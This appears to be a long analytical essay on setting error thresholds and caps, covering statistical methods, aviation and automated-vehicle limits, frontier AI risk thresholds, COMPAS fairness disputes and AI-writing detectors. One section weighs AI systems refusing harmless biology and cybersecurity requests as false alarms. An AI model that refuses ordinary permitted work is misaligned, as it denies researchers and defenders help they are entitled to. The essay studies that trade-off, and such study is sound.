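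Sometimes nobody knows r even roughly. Suppose three experts put it at 10, 100 and 10,000, and the clinic has no reason to trust one more than the others. The cost of misses is proportional to r, so minimizing expected cost means using the average, 3,370, which gives a threshold of 0.03%. If the third expert had said 1,000, the average would be 370 and the threshold 0.27%, nine times as high. The most extreme guess, usually the hardest to check, would largely decide how many people the clinic examines.

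A mistake can also violate a right that nobody is supposed to trade for other benefits. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) prohibits a fully automated vehicle's driving system from weighing people by their personal characteristics when it can't avoid endangering someone's life. A manufacturer couldn't justify a car that favored young people, even by showing that it saved more years of life.

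### Does a limit only hide a ratio?

People who prefer to minimize expected cost reply that a limit is a cost ratio in disguise. For error rates, the mathematics is on their side. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, which *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) restates, describes the best rule under a cap on one error. Applied to the clinic with a cap on misses, the rule with the fewest false alarms flags everyone whose likelihood ratio is above some number k. The cheapest rule for a given r has the same form, as on the ROC curve, and the two rules match when

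r = (healthy people / sick people) / k

If a 10% cap on misses puts k at 2.5, the clinic is acting as if r were 19.6. If prevalence then falls to 0.5%, the same cap implies an r of 79.6, although the disease is no deadlier. Van Calster and colleagues raised this objection to fixed sensitivities.

The implied ratio is a useful check. Suppose that by lowering the cap from 10% to 5%, the clinic would find 10 more sick people but cause 3,000 more false alarms. It should ask whether anyone would defend 300 more false alarms for each additional sick person found.

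But the reply shows only that an observer can work out a ratio from a limit. It doesn't help someone who has no credible r to start from, whereas a limit can come from elsewhere, such as the accident rate people already live with. The reply also doesn't fit the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics, which isn't a rate. Calling the ratio there infinite would give a threshold of zero. At that threshold the clinic would have to examine everybody, which is the only way it can obey a rule like "never miss a cancer". A car, though, can always obey the ban by not using people's characteristics. Absolute prohibitions make sense where obeying them is always possible, and elsewhere the limit has to be a rate above zero.

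A better objection is that capping one kind of mistake doesn't limit the other. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) uses data from COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, to show that the other error rate can remain high. It proposes leaving some cases undecided and capping both error rates among the rest.

The clinic's handover to a radiologist works this way. Suppose the clinic wants to miss at most 15% of sick people and raise false alarms for at most 5% of healthy ones. Setting A raises too many false alarms, and setting B misses too many sick people. With handover, the system itself classifies 160 sick people and misses 20 of them (12.5%), and it classifies 9,016 healthy people and flags 196 (2.2%). This meets both limits but requires 824 extra readings by the radiologist. Combining both kinds of mistake into a single error rate of 2.4% would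 hide the misses, just as accuracy does.

### Capping an error with confidence

Neyman-Pearson classification caps the rate of the worse error and minimizes the other. It is named after the statisticians whose tests, published in 1928 and 1933, treat two hypotheses with the same asymmetry. Those tests usually cap the chance of one error at 5%. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes this limit as a longstanding convention, so a hospital that borrows it has not made a judgment about its own patients.

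Moving the threshold until the observed error rate meets a cap does not reliably keep the true error rate below it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each, with a cap of 5%. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true error rate below 5%. Cross-validation did no better. According to Feng and colleagues, cost-sensitive methods have the same weakness, even when tuned until the observed rate equals the cap.

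Tong and colleagues' solution is to leave a safety margin and calculate how big it must be. For a cap on misses, it works like this:

1. Choose the cap, α, and an acceptable chance, δ, that the true miss rate is above it.
2. Take n sick people whom the model hasn't trained on, score them, and sort the scores.
3. Find the largest number of misses, m, for which the probability below is no more than δ.
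4. Set the threshold so that it misses m of these people.

The probability in step 3 is the chance of seeing m or fewer misses among n people if the true miss rate were exactly α:

sum over i from 0 to m of C(n, i) × α^i × (1 − α)^(n − i)

Suppose the clinic buys a system that another company trained, so it can use all 200 of its own sick people to set the threshold. With a cap of 10% and a δ of 5%, m is 12, so the clinic has to choose a threshold that finds 94% of these people to be confident of finding 90% in future. If it had chosen setting A from these records because that setting missed exactly 20 people, there would be a 56% chance that the true miss rate was above 10%.

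The margin causes more false alarms, because a lower threshold flags more healthy people. It also grows as data get scarcer. With 100 sick people, m is only 4. If there are fewer than 29, no threshold qualifies, and the clinic can keep to the cap only by flagging everyone.

### Conformal risk control

A newer method gives a weaker guarantee but needs less data, and it works for errors that aren't simply right or wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from a loss, a number for how bad the result is in each case. The loss has a maximum, B, and must never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. The steps are:

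1. Choose the highest acceptable average loss, α.
2. Run the system on n held-out cases with known answers, and calculate the average loss at each setting.
3. Choose the least cautious setting at which

(n × average loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B stands for the next case, which is assumed to go as badly as possible. The expected loss on that case is then no more than α.

For the clinic, the cases are its 200 sick people, and the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With α at 10%, the rule becomes (misses + 1) / 201 ≤ 0.10, which allows 19 misses. Setting A misses 20, one too many, so the clinic has to lower the threshold until it catches one more sick person.

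| Rule for a 10% cap on misses | Misses allowed among 200 sick people | Among 100 | Fewest sick people needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate at or below the cap | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Conformal risk control | 19 | 9 | 9 |
| Neyman-Pearson, 95% confidence | 12 | 4 | 29 |

The two methods give different guarantees. The expected loss in conformal risk control is an average over both the calibration data and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. If many clinics used the method, their average miss rate would be at most 10%, but quite a few could exceed that. A regulator approving a method for a whole country might accept this, but a patient at one clinic has more reason to want the Neyman-Pearson guarantee.

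Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps in the gut, where a model marks the polyp's pixels. They capped the missed share of polyp pixels at 10%, set the threshold on 1,000 images and checked it on 781 others. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The missed share averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. The choice of loss matters here too, because a model could meet this cap either by trimming the edge of every polyp, which is harmless, or by missing one polyp in ten completely.

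The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together wouldn't change the probabilities. In practice, future cases have to resemble the calibration data. The mammography software upgrade that tripled an AI system's recall rate would have immediately violated this assumption.

The guarantee also fails if the loss can rise as the setting becomes more cautious. For example, the share of flags that are wrong can go up or down as the threshold moves. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the average loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum. They fix this by replacing the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This is safe, but more cautious than necessary unless the loss already falls almost steadily. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof depends on stability,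 meaning roughly that adding one more case barely affects the result. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) develops guarantees for the same problem with limited data.

### Aviation's severity classes

None of these methods helps choose the cap. Safety engineers choose it by classifying how bad a failure would be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines the classes for large airplanes in *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

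| Class of failure | Effect on people | Highest rate per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort for passengers, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | 1 in 1 billion |

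Each step up in severity lowers the allowed rate a hundredfold. The severity classes are too broad to infer from this that regulators consider a hazardous failure 100 times as bad as a major one. For example, a failure that would kill two people has the same limit as one that would kill 300.

The figure of 1 in a billion comes from Concorde, the supersonic airliner. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in the airplane's systems caused a tenth of them. They decided that such faults should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours on Concorde. They then assumed at most 100 ways for the systems to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each less than one failure per billion flight hours. Both the tenth and the 100 were rough guesses, but the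 starting point was an observed accident rate.

The FAA doesn't accept a calculated failure rate on its own. No single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable, and a calculated rate below 1 in a billion isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### Automated vehicles in the EU and UK

The EU's 2022 regulation takes a similar but less strict approach to driverless vehicles. The vehicle must be free of "unreasonable risk", meaning that its overall risk must not exceed that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. The manufacturer proposes its own acceptance criteria, and a footnote suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they show that it leads to the same result.

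*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) did not change that figure when it amended the rules in March. It added requirements for automated valet parking, so that manufacturers could sell these systems without the usual cap of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. A car that parks itself at up to 30 km/h must avoid colliding with anything in its path. The rules are less strict at higher speeds, where avoiding every collision is not always physically possible. With a speed difference of 60 km/h, an automated car whose passengers wear seat belts must avoid hitting a road user who cuts in more than 1.64 seconds before impact, but not necessarily one who cuts in later.

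In June 2026, the UK government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposed that self-driving vehicles be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, without setting a numerical target. This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes drunk and distracted people. The consultation gives several reasons for not setting a number: small trials won't produce enough data, there is no clear benchmark because safety varies so much between roads, and collision counts arrive too late to help decide whether to authorize a vehicle. It would instead judge vehicles by how they drive, for example whether they anticipate hazards. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation ran until September 9, and the final statement should go before Parliament in 2027.

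Some people who responded to an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard than "careful and competent". The government answers that a higher standard would delay vehicles that are likely to save lives. It therefore chose the limit by weighing the mistake of approving a dangerous vehicle against the mistake of keeping out a safe one. This method seems right to me, though it gives considerable support to the view that every limit implies a ratio between the costs of two kinds of mistake.

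In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported on global rules that take a similar approach. A UN session report on GlobalAutoRegs says the rules rely more on manufacturers' safety cases and on monitoring vehicles in use than on strict pass/fail tests.

### What should tighten a limit

Aviation's classes depend on severity, but how much a failure matters can also depend on how far it spreads and how soon someone can stop it.

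The limit should depend first on how many people are exposed. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 means one mistake a year for a clinic that screens 10,000 people a year, and 10,000 mistakes a day for an AI service that handles 100 million requests a day. The people responsible should therefore decide how many mistakes they can accept in total and divide by the number of cases to get the allowed error rate, much as the Concorde regulators divided their total among 100 kinds of failure.

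Copies of one system also tend to fail together. Suppose 100 hospitals each face a 1% chance per year that their screening system fails. If the systems are independent, about one hospital's system fails in a typical year, and neighboring hospitals can take its patients. If all 100 use the same model with the same flaw, they face a 1% chance per year of all failing at once. The expected number of failures is the same, but in the second case patients have nowhere else to go. The FAA counts failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent. By that standard, two copies of one AI model checking each other's work would not count as a backup.

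The harm from a fault also depends on how long it goes unnoticed. A fault that causes 10 extra misses a week will cause 10 if staff find it within a week, and 1,040 if they take two years. The FAA tells manufacturers to eliminate dangerous hidden failures where practical, and to shorten the time that the remaining ones can go unnoticed. A hospital can call back a patient it wrongly sent home, but some harms can't be undone even if someone notices them immediately, such as teaching a person how to build a weapon.

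### What a clean record can prove

A strict limit is only useful if someone can check that a system meets it. Suppose a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that the record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The Neyman-Pearson formula gives the same result when m is zero.

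| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |
| 1 death in 10 million hours (the EU's figure for vehicles) | About 30 million hours |
| 1 failure in 1 billion hours (catastrophic failures in aviation) | About 3 billion hours |

A single mistake during testing raises the number of trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 from 2,995 to about 4,740. The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use, so 3,000 rewordings of one question don't count as 3,000 trials.

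A system that meets an error limit can still fail certification if the test is too small. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, wanted to certify that language models answer no more than 15% of questions with a false premise. One model answered 8 out of 77, or about 10%, but it didn't qualify because the upper bound on its true rate was 18%. On a separate set of questions, its rate was 6.6%.

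For road deaths, collecting enough driving hours is just about feasible. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving 10 hours a day, would take about five and a half years to reach 30 million hours without a death. The UK consultation cites research by Waymo, a US robotaxi company, that covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, that is about 2.8 million hours, less than a tenth of what the EU's figure would require. Those hours were enough to find an 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes, because such crashes are much more common than deaths. Using injuries as a guide to deaths is reasonable, but it assumes that driverless cars don't have some rare and unusually deadly way of failing.

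Testing alone is an impractical way to show that a system meets aviation's strictest limit. A thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to log the 3 billion hours needed. Engineers get around this by combining independent systems. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, and 300,000 hours without a failure are enough to test each one. This calculation depends on the systems failing independently. If even one failure in 1,000 takes out both, the joint rate rises to 1 in 100 million hours, ten times the limit. The FAA also accepts that nobody can test complex software exhaustively, so it asks for a more rigorous development process when a failure would be worse.

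### Refusing harmless requests

General-purpose AI systems sometimes refuse harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones. Such a refusal is a false alarm, and answering a dangerous request is a miss. The argument for accepting more false alarms in biology and cybersecurity than in ordinary use is that a miss in those fields could do much more harm.

In an invented example, an AI system receives a million questions about biology, 10 of them from people who want to hurt others. A filter stops 9 of the 10 but also refuses 1% of the harmless questions, which is about 10,000 refusals, or about 1,100 for each dangerous question it stops. Nobody would accept that ratio to prevent offensive jokes. But if each dangerous answer had a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to an attack that killed 10,000 people, it would cause 0.1 deaths on average. The filter would then be worth having if a needless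 refusal did less harm than a 1 in 11,000 chance of someone's death, which is surely true of most refusals.

The weakest part of this calculation is the 1 in 100,000 figure, because nobody knows the true value. If it were 1 in 100 million, the bar for a refusal would fall to a 1 in 11 million chance of death, and the case for the filter would be much less clear. A fixed limit on misses is most attractive when a probability is this uncertain, because the developer doesn't have to settle on a number that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

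Needless refusals also do more harm in some fields than in others. In ordinary use they are mostly an annoyance, but in biology and cybersecurity the people refused include vaccine researchers and the staff who protect hospital networks. Misses are more harmful in these fields too, but a filter whose strictness is based only on the severity of misses would be too strict.

Anyone judging such a filter needs to know how often it refuses harmless requests within the field, because an average over all use would hide that rate. If biology makes up 1% of requests, a filter that refuses a fifth of harmless biology requests adds only 0.2 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. Evidence on misses is harder to get. Showing that a filter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests takes about 3,000 independent test requests without a miss, and people who intend harm don't choose their requests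 at random, so a random test sample may not represent what they would send.

### Numerical limits on catastrophic risk

AI developers already have fixed limits of a kind, but most don't contain numbers. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 developers signed commitments on the safety of their most advanced models, and companies have since published frameworks specifying which capabilities would trigger extra safeguards or a pause. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds these thresholds largely qualitative. The concern behind a phrase like "meaningful uplift" toward a biological weapon is the right one, but reasonable people could disagree about whether a model had reached that threshold.

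*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that combines a fixed limit with a trade-off. The company will stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios and the company can't reduce the risk. Below that level, it weighs risks against benefits. British nuclear regulation has a similar structure but uses numerical limits. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), it treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

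Many AI organizations instead look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that they choose different baselines. A limit on marginal risk alone can also let total risk keep growing. If each new model may add 10% to the risk from the models already available, ten releases can multiply the total by about 2.6 without any of them exceeding the limit.

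*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues for more quantitative limits. It notes that there is no widely agreed line between acceptable and intolerable AI risk, and proposes working toward one with Bayesian networks, which break a scenario into steps and estimate the probability of each given the others. For a cyberattack, the steps might be that someone attempts it, the AI makes a real difference, defenses fail, and the damage is severe.

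The obvious objection is false precision. If the estimate for each of those four steps could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, the result could be off by a factor of 81 in either direction. A developer that wanted to release a model could probably find defensible estimates that put the model under the limit. Observation couldn't settle the matter either, because confirming a limit of one catastrophe in a million years would take about 3 million years without one. Aviation's number came from a record of real accidents, but no such record exists for catastrophes caused by AI.

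A limit that seems strict for one model may not be strict once the risks from all models are added up, so the total acceptable risk also has to be divided among them. If 20 developers each run 5 models, and each model is allowed a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe per year, the combined risk is about 1 in 10,000 per year.

These objections count against treating the final number as a measurement, but less against having a number at all, since "meaningful uplift" depends on the same unknown probabilities without stating them. With a network of steps, critics can see which estimate they disagree with, and some of the steps are common enough to test, such as how often a model's help lets a novice complete a harmless stand-in task. AI would be well suited to the FAA's approach, which treats meeting its numbers as part of the evidence a design needs but doesn't let a calculation excuse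 a single point of failure or overrule experience.

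## When one threshold gives groups different mistakes

The error rates and limits discussed so far are averages over everyone a system scores. An average can hide large differences between groups, even when the scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone.

Suppose a system scores 1,000 people in each of two groups, giving each person a risk of either 0.6 or 0.2. The scores are calibrated in both groups, so 60% of the people who score 0.6 are true cases, as are 20% of those who score 0.2. The system flags anyone who scores 0.5 or above. In group 1, 500 people score 0.6, compared with 200 in group 2.

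| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 300 | 120 |
| False alarms | 200 | 80 |
| Misses | 100 | 160 |
| Non-cases left alone | 400 | 640 |
| Prevalence | 40% | 28% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False alarm rate (share of non-cases flagged) | 33% | 11% |
| Miss rate (share of true cases passed over) | 25% | 57% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, and people with the same risk get the same decision. But the system wrongly flags a third of the non-cases in group 1 and only a ninth of those in group 2, while it misses most of the true cases in group 2. These differences hurt innocent people in group 1 if a flag leads to jail, and sick people in group 2 if it leads to treatment.

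### The COMPAS dispute

A gap like this started a long argument in 2016 about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examined people in Broward County, Florida, scored before trial in 2013 and 2014. It counted a medium or high score as a flag and a new arrest within two years as a true case.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
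|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| False alarm rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica, a news organization, concluded from the last two rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected the charge and pointed to the second row, where a flag is about equally likely to be right for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also rejected it in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, arguing that the scores were calibrated.

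The two sides were mostly citing correct numbers that measured different things. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) did find a data-processing error, which inflated the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1% and distorted the predictive values. But the error barely changed the false alarm and miss rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calculates how the gap in false alarm rates would affect sentences if each flag added a fixed penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average penalties would be the fixed penalty times the difference in their false alarm rates. If a flag added 12 months, Black defendants who would not be arrested again would serve about 2.6 months more, on average, than white defendants who would not be arrested again.

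Chouldechova finds that a large gap between the groups remains even at a higher cutoff than ProPublica's, which some critics had called too low. She also cites estimates that a miss costs 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm, which would put the threshold for a flag between about 6% and 28% risk of rearrest. By ProPublica's count, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants with *low* scores were arrested again, so even at the lowest ratio the court would flag low scorers too. This is a reason to doubt that the ratios suit a decision as severe as jail.

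### What the impossibility results prove

Chouldechova shows that the gap wasn't an accident of COMPAS. The four quantities in the table above are tied together by one equation, where p is prevalence and PPV is positive predictive value:

false alarm rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − miss rate)

This follows from counting true cases and false alarms. The flagged true cases make up p × (1 − miss rate) of the group. Multiplying that share by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the false alarms, and dividing by 1 − p expresses them as a share of the non-cases. For group 1, the equation gives a false alarm rate of 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.75, or 33%. If group 2 had the same PPV and miss rate, its false alarm rate would be only 19% because its prevalence is lower.

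So when prevalence differs and some flags are wrong, two groups can have the same value for any two of PPV, false alarm rate and miss rate, but not for all three. If the system flagged only a third of the people in group 1 who score 0.6, chosen at random, both groups would have a PPV of 60% and a false alarm rate of 11%, but group 1's miss rate would rise to 75%, compared with 57% in group 2.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result about the scores themselves, which doesn't depend on any threshold. They consider three conditions:

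- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- True cases have the same average score in both groups.
- Non-cases have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or prevalence is equal. The reason is short. In a calibrated system, the scores in a group add up to its number of true cases. If true cases average x and non-cases average y, then p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which rearranges to

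p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x)

Two groups with the same x and y must therefore have the same p, unless x is 1 and y is 0 (perfect prediction). In the example, true cases average 0.50 in group 1 and 0.37 in group 2, and non-cases average 0.33 and 0.24. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the three conditions can't all hold even approximately unless prediction is nearly perfect or prevalence is nearly equal.

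These results apply to human judges as much as to software. They don't show that a gap as large as the one in COMPAS was unavoidable, though people often read them that way. If a better system scored everyone in the example at either 0.95 or 0.05, with the same prevalences, the gaps would remain but be much smaller. The false alarm rates would be 3.2% and 1.8%, and the miss rates 8% and 13%.

The results also don't show that arrest is the right outcome to predict. COMPAS predicts arrests, and police don't arrest everyone who commits a crime. If about 44% of each group reoffended, and police caught 90% of the reoffenders in group 1 but 63% of those in group 2, the arrest rates would be about 40% and 28%. A score can therefore be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate the difference in how often the two groups reoffend.

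The mathematics also doesn't determine which condition to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Berk, Heidari and colleagues, in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, count at least six kinds of fairness to choose from.

### Different prevalence or a worse model

It helps to find out why the gap exists before choosing a remedy. In the example, prevalence differs between the groups, but the scores are equally trustworthy for both. In other cases the model works worse for one group, and the impossibility results don't justify the gap.

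One sign is that the same score means different things for different groups. ProPublica found that among defendants COMPAS rated high risk, 61.2% of men were arrested again within two years, but only 47.5% of women. A judge who treated the two ratings alike was holding women to a stricter standard. Northpointe sold a separate version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County didn't use it. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), which tests COMPAS on Hispanic defendants, warns that tools developed mainly on White people may not work as well for minority groups.

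Checking calibration in each group catches this fault but not a subtler one. Suppose group 3 also has a prevalence of 40%, but the system has so little information about its members that it gives everyone a score of 0.4. Those scores are calibrated, but at a threshold of 0.5 the system flags nobody and misses all 400 true cases, compared with 100 in group 1. Prevalence is the same in both groups, so the whole gap comes from poor information. A hospital or court should therefore also compare how well the scores separate cases from non-cases within each group.

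### What each remedy costs

The table applies four policies to groups 1 and 2, counting a miss as exactly as bad as a false alarm (r = 1).

| | Group 1 false alarms | Group 1 misses | Group 2 false alarms | Group 2 misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 200 (33%) | 100 (25%) | 80 (11%) | 160 (57%) | 540 |
| Equal false alarm rates | 200 (33%) | 100 (25%) | 240 (33%) | 120 (43%) | 660 |
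| Both error rates equal | 133 (22%) | 200 (50%) | 160 (22%) | 140 (50%) | 633 |
| Better data on group 2 | 200 (33%) | 100 (25%) | 110 (15%) | 40 (14%) | 450 |

**Using one threshold** has the lowest total cost of any policy that uses the existing scores, and people with the same risk get the same decision. The objection is that non-cases in group 1 bear most of the false alarms because of what other members of their group do. That is harder to defend if past mistreatment helped cause the difference in prevalence.

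If the scores are miscalibrated for one group, as COMPAS scores were for women, separate thresholds hold everyone to the same standard of actual risk. Recalibrating each group's scores has the same effect. The case is harder when the scores are already calibrated and the purpose is to equalize an error rate. To match the false alarm rates, the system in the example also has to flag 200 of the people in group 2 who score 0.2. This finds 40 more true cases and raises 160 more false alarms, all in group 2, and nobody in group 1 is better off.

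**Making both error rates equal** means flagging only two-thirds of the people in group 1 who score 0.6, and one in eight of those in group 2 who score 0.2. This is attractive because a person's chance of suffering a mistake no longer depends on their group. But the policy leaves 167 people with a 60% risk unflagged while flagging 100 with a 20% risk, and across both groups it produces 80 more misses and 13 more false alarms. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) finds, using data from Broward County, that such a trade-off with public safety can be large in practice.

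**Better data.** The last row assumes a further test that raises the scores of 150 people in group 2 from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers the other 650 to about 0.06. The test finds 120 more true cases, with 30 more false alarms. Getting better data is the best option when someone will pay for it, and the obvious one when a model works worse for one group. But it takes time and can mean collecting more information about people who already face more scrutiny. It also won't remove a gap caused by different prevalence between groups unless prediction becomes nearly perfect.

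The law limits how thresholds can be set for different groups. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on hiring tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A government agency that set thresholds by race would have to satisfy strict scrutiny, the courts' most demanding test. Courts are more lenient about sex. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of a COMPAS score that took sex into account, because including sex made the score more accurate. A single threshold can also be unlawful, since an employer may have to justify a test that rejects one group far more often than another. The rules differ by country and by use, so a threshold that is routine in medicine could be illegal in hiring.

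I think one threshold on real risk is the right default, provided that somebody has checked the scores in each group and the recorded outcome fairly measures what matters. If either condition isn't met, treating equal scores equally isn't worth much.

### AI-writing detectors

Detectors that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text raise the same problem. Researchers usually measure false alarms on texts they know people wrote, so differences in how common AI-written text is in each group can't explain a gap in those rates. If a detector flags more of these texts when the writer learned English later in life, the way it scores them is at fault.

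Vendors aim for very few false alarms. Turnitin, whose software many universities use, told EdWeek Market Brief (*Turnitin Latest Company to Debut AI-Writing Detection Tool*) that it flags text only when it is 98% sure the text is AI-written, to keep the false alarm rate under 1%. If that 98% is calibrated, the company is treating one false accusation as equal to 49 misses, and it leaves a text that is 95% likely to be AI-written unflagged. Turnitin says a test on 800,000 documents from before GPT supported the 1% figure, which applies to documents where the tool marks more than 20% of the text as AI-written.

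Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, measured the trade-off for other detectors, using 1,992 human texts and matching texts from AI models that are now older. When they raised the cutoff of one detector, OriginalityAI, from 0.1 to 0.3, its false alarm rate fell from 0.27% to 0.11%, a difference of about three texts, while its miss rate on text by Claude Opus 4 rose from 30% to 35%. Raising the cutoff to 0.9 increased the miss rate to 42% and did not prevent any more false alarms.

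They recommend that institutions set a fixed limit on false alarms, which they call a "policy cap", and then pick the detector that misses the least AI text within that limit. Pangram did best under every cap and made no false alarms at a cutoff of 0.5. However, finding no false alarms in 1,992 texts only rules out rates above about 0.15%. The texts were news stories, blogs, reviews, résumés and novels, so the result may not apply to essays by students writing in a second language.

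Even a low false positive rate can produce many false accusations. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do) recounts that Vanderbilt University ran about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year, calculated that a 1% rate implied about 750 false accusations, and switched the detector off. An average rate can also hide differences between groups. If non-native writers wrote a tenth of those papers, and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of theirs and 0.56% of the rest, the average would still be about 1%, but non-native writers would receive about half of the false accusations.

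In a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford, seven detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written an average of 61% of 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English proficiency exam, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a follow-up in which the detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT made their word choices more like a native speaker's, and more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them. The detectors seem to have treated plain, predictable wording as a sign of AI.

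Ninety-one essays is a small sample, and the two sets differed in more than the writers' first language. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin responded that its own detector had a significant gap only on texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. The paper also mentions anecdotal reports that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI.

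Later studies find a smaller and less consistent problem. In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (2025), Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Most detectors flagged English learners' essays more often, but usually by a small margin. The gap was about 18 points for one detector that did no better than guessing overall, and about 0.1 points for Desklib, the most accurate. Seven detectors flagged non-White English learners significantly more often than other students, but only one did so for White English learners. Sample size may explain part of this difference, because there were 9,443 essays by non-White English learners and 1,221 by White English learners, and a real gap is harder to confirm with fewer essays.

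Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers before and after professional editing, so that the author and content stayed the same. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false alarm rates of 13 publicly available detectors ranged from 0% to 100% at their standard settings. Editing lowered MAGE's rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%. Style clearly affects the scores, but unpolished English is not always at a disadvantage. The study included no native writers, so it can't show whether non-native writers fare worse. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found no systematic bias against non-native speakers of Czech in three families of detectors.

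The 2023 result probably holds for the detectors of that time and for some weak ones still in use, but it is a poor guide to the best current ones. A university can't tell from an average false-alarm rate which kind of detector it has, but it could apply its cap to the group with the highest rate. To show that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of non-native writers, the university would have to test it on 299 essays that such students certainly wrote themselves and get no flags. Meeting the cap may require a higher threshold for everyone, which would let more AI-written essays through.

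### When the same mistake hurts one group more

Even when error rates are equal across groups, the same mistake can do more harm to some people than to others. A false accusation of cheating is bad for any student, but an international student may also lose the right to stay in the country. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* notes that the student complaints body for England and Wales published four cases about AI-related misconduct in July 2025, and that three of them involved international or second-language students. Four published cases can't establish a rate, but they are a reason to ask who is harmed.

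When the harm differs between groups, so does the cost ratio, and the formula gives different thresholds even with perfect scores. Suppose patients in group 1 see a doctor regularly, so a miss is as bad as one false alarm, while patients in group 2 have no doctor, so a miss is as bad as five false alarms. The threshold for group 2 falls to 17%, and the system should flag everyone in that group. This causes 640 more false alarms but prevents 160 misses, so the group's total cost drops from 880 to 720.

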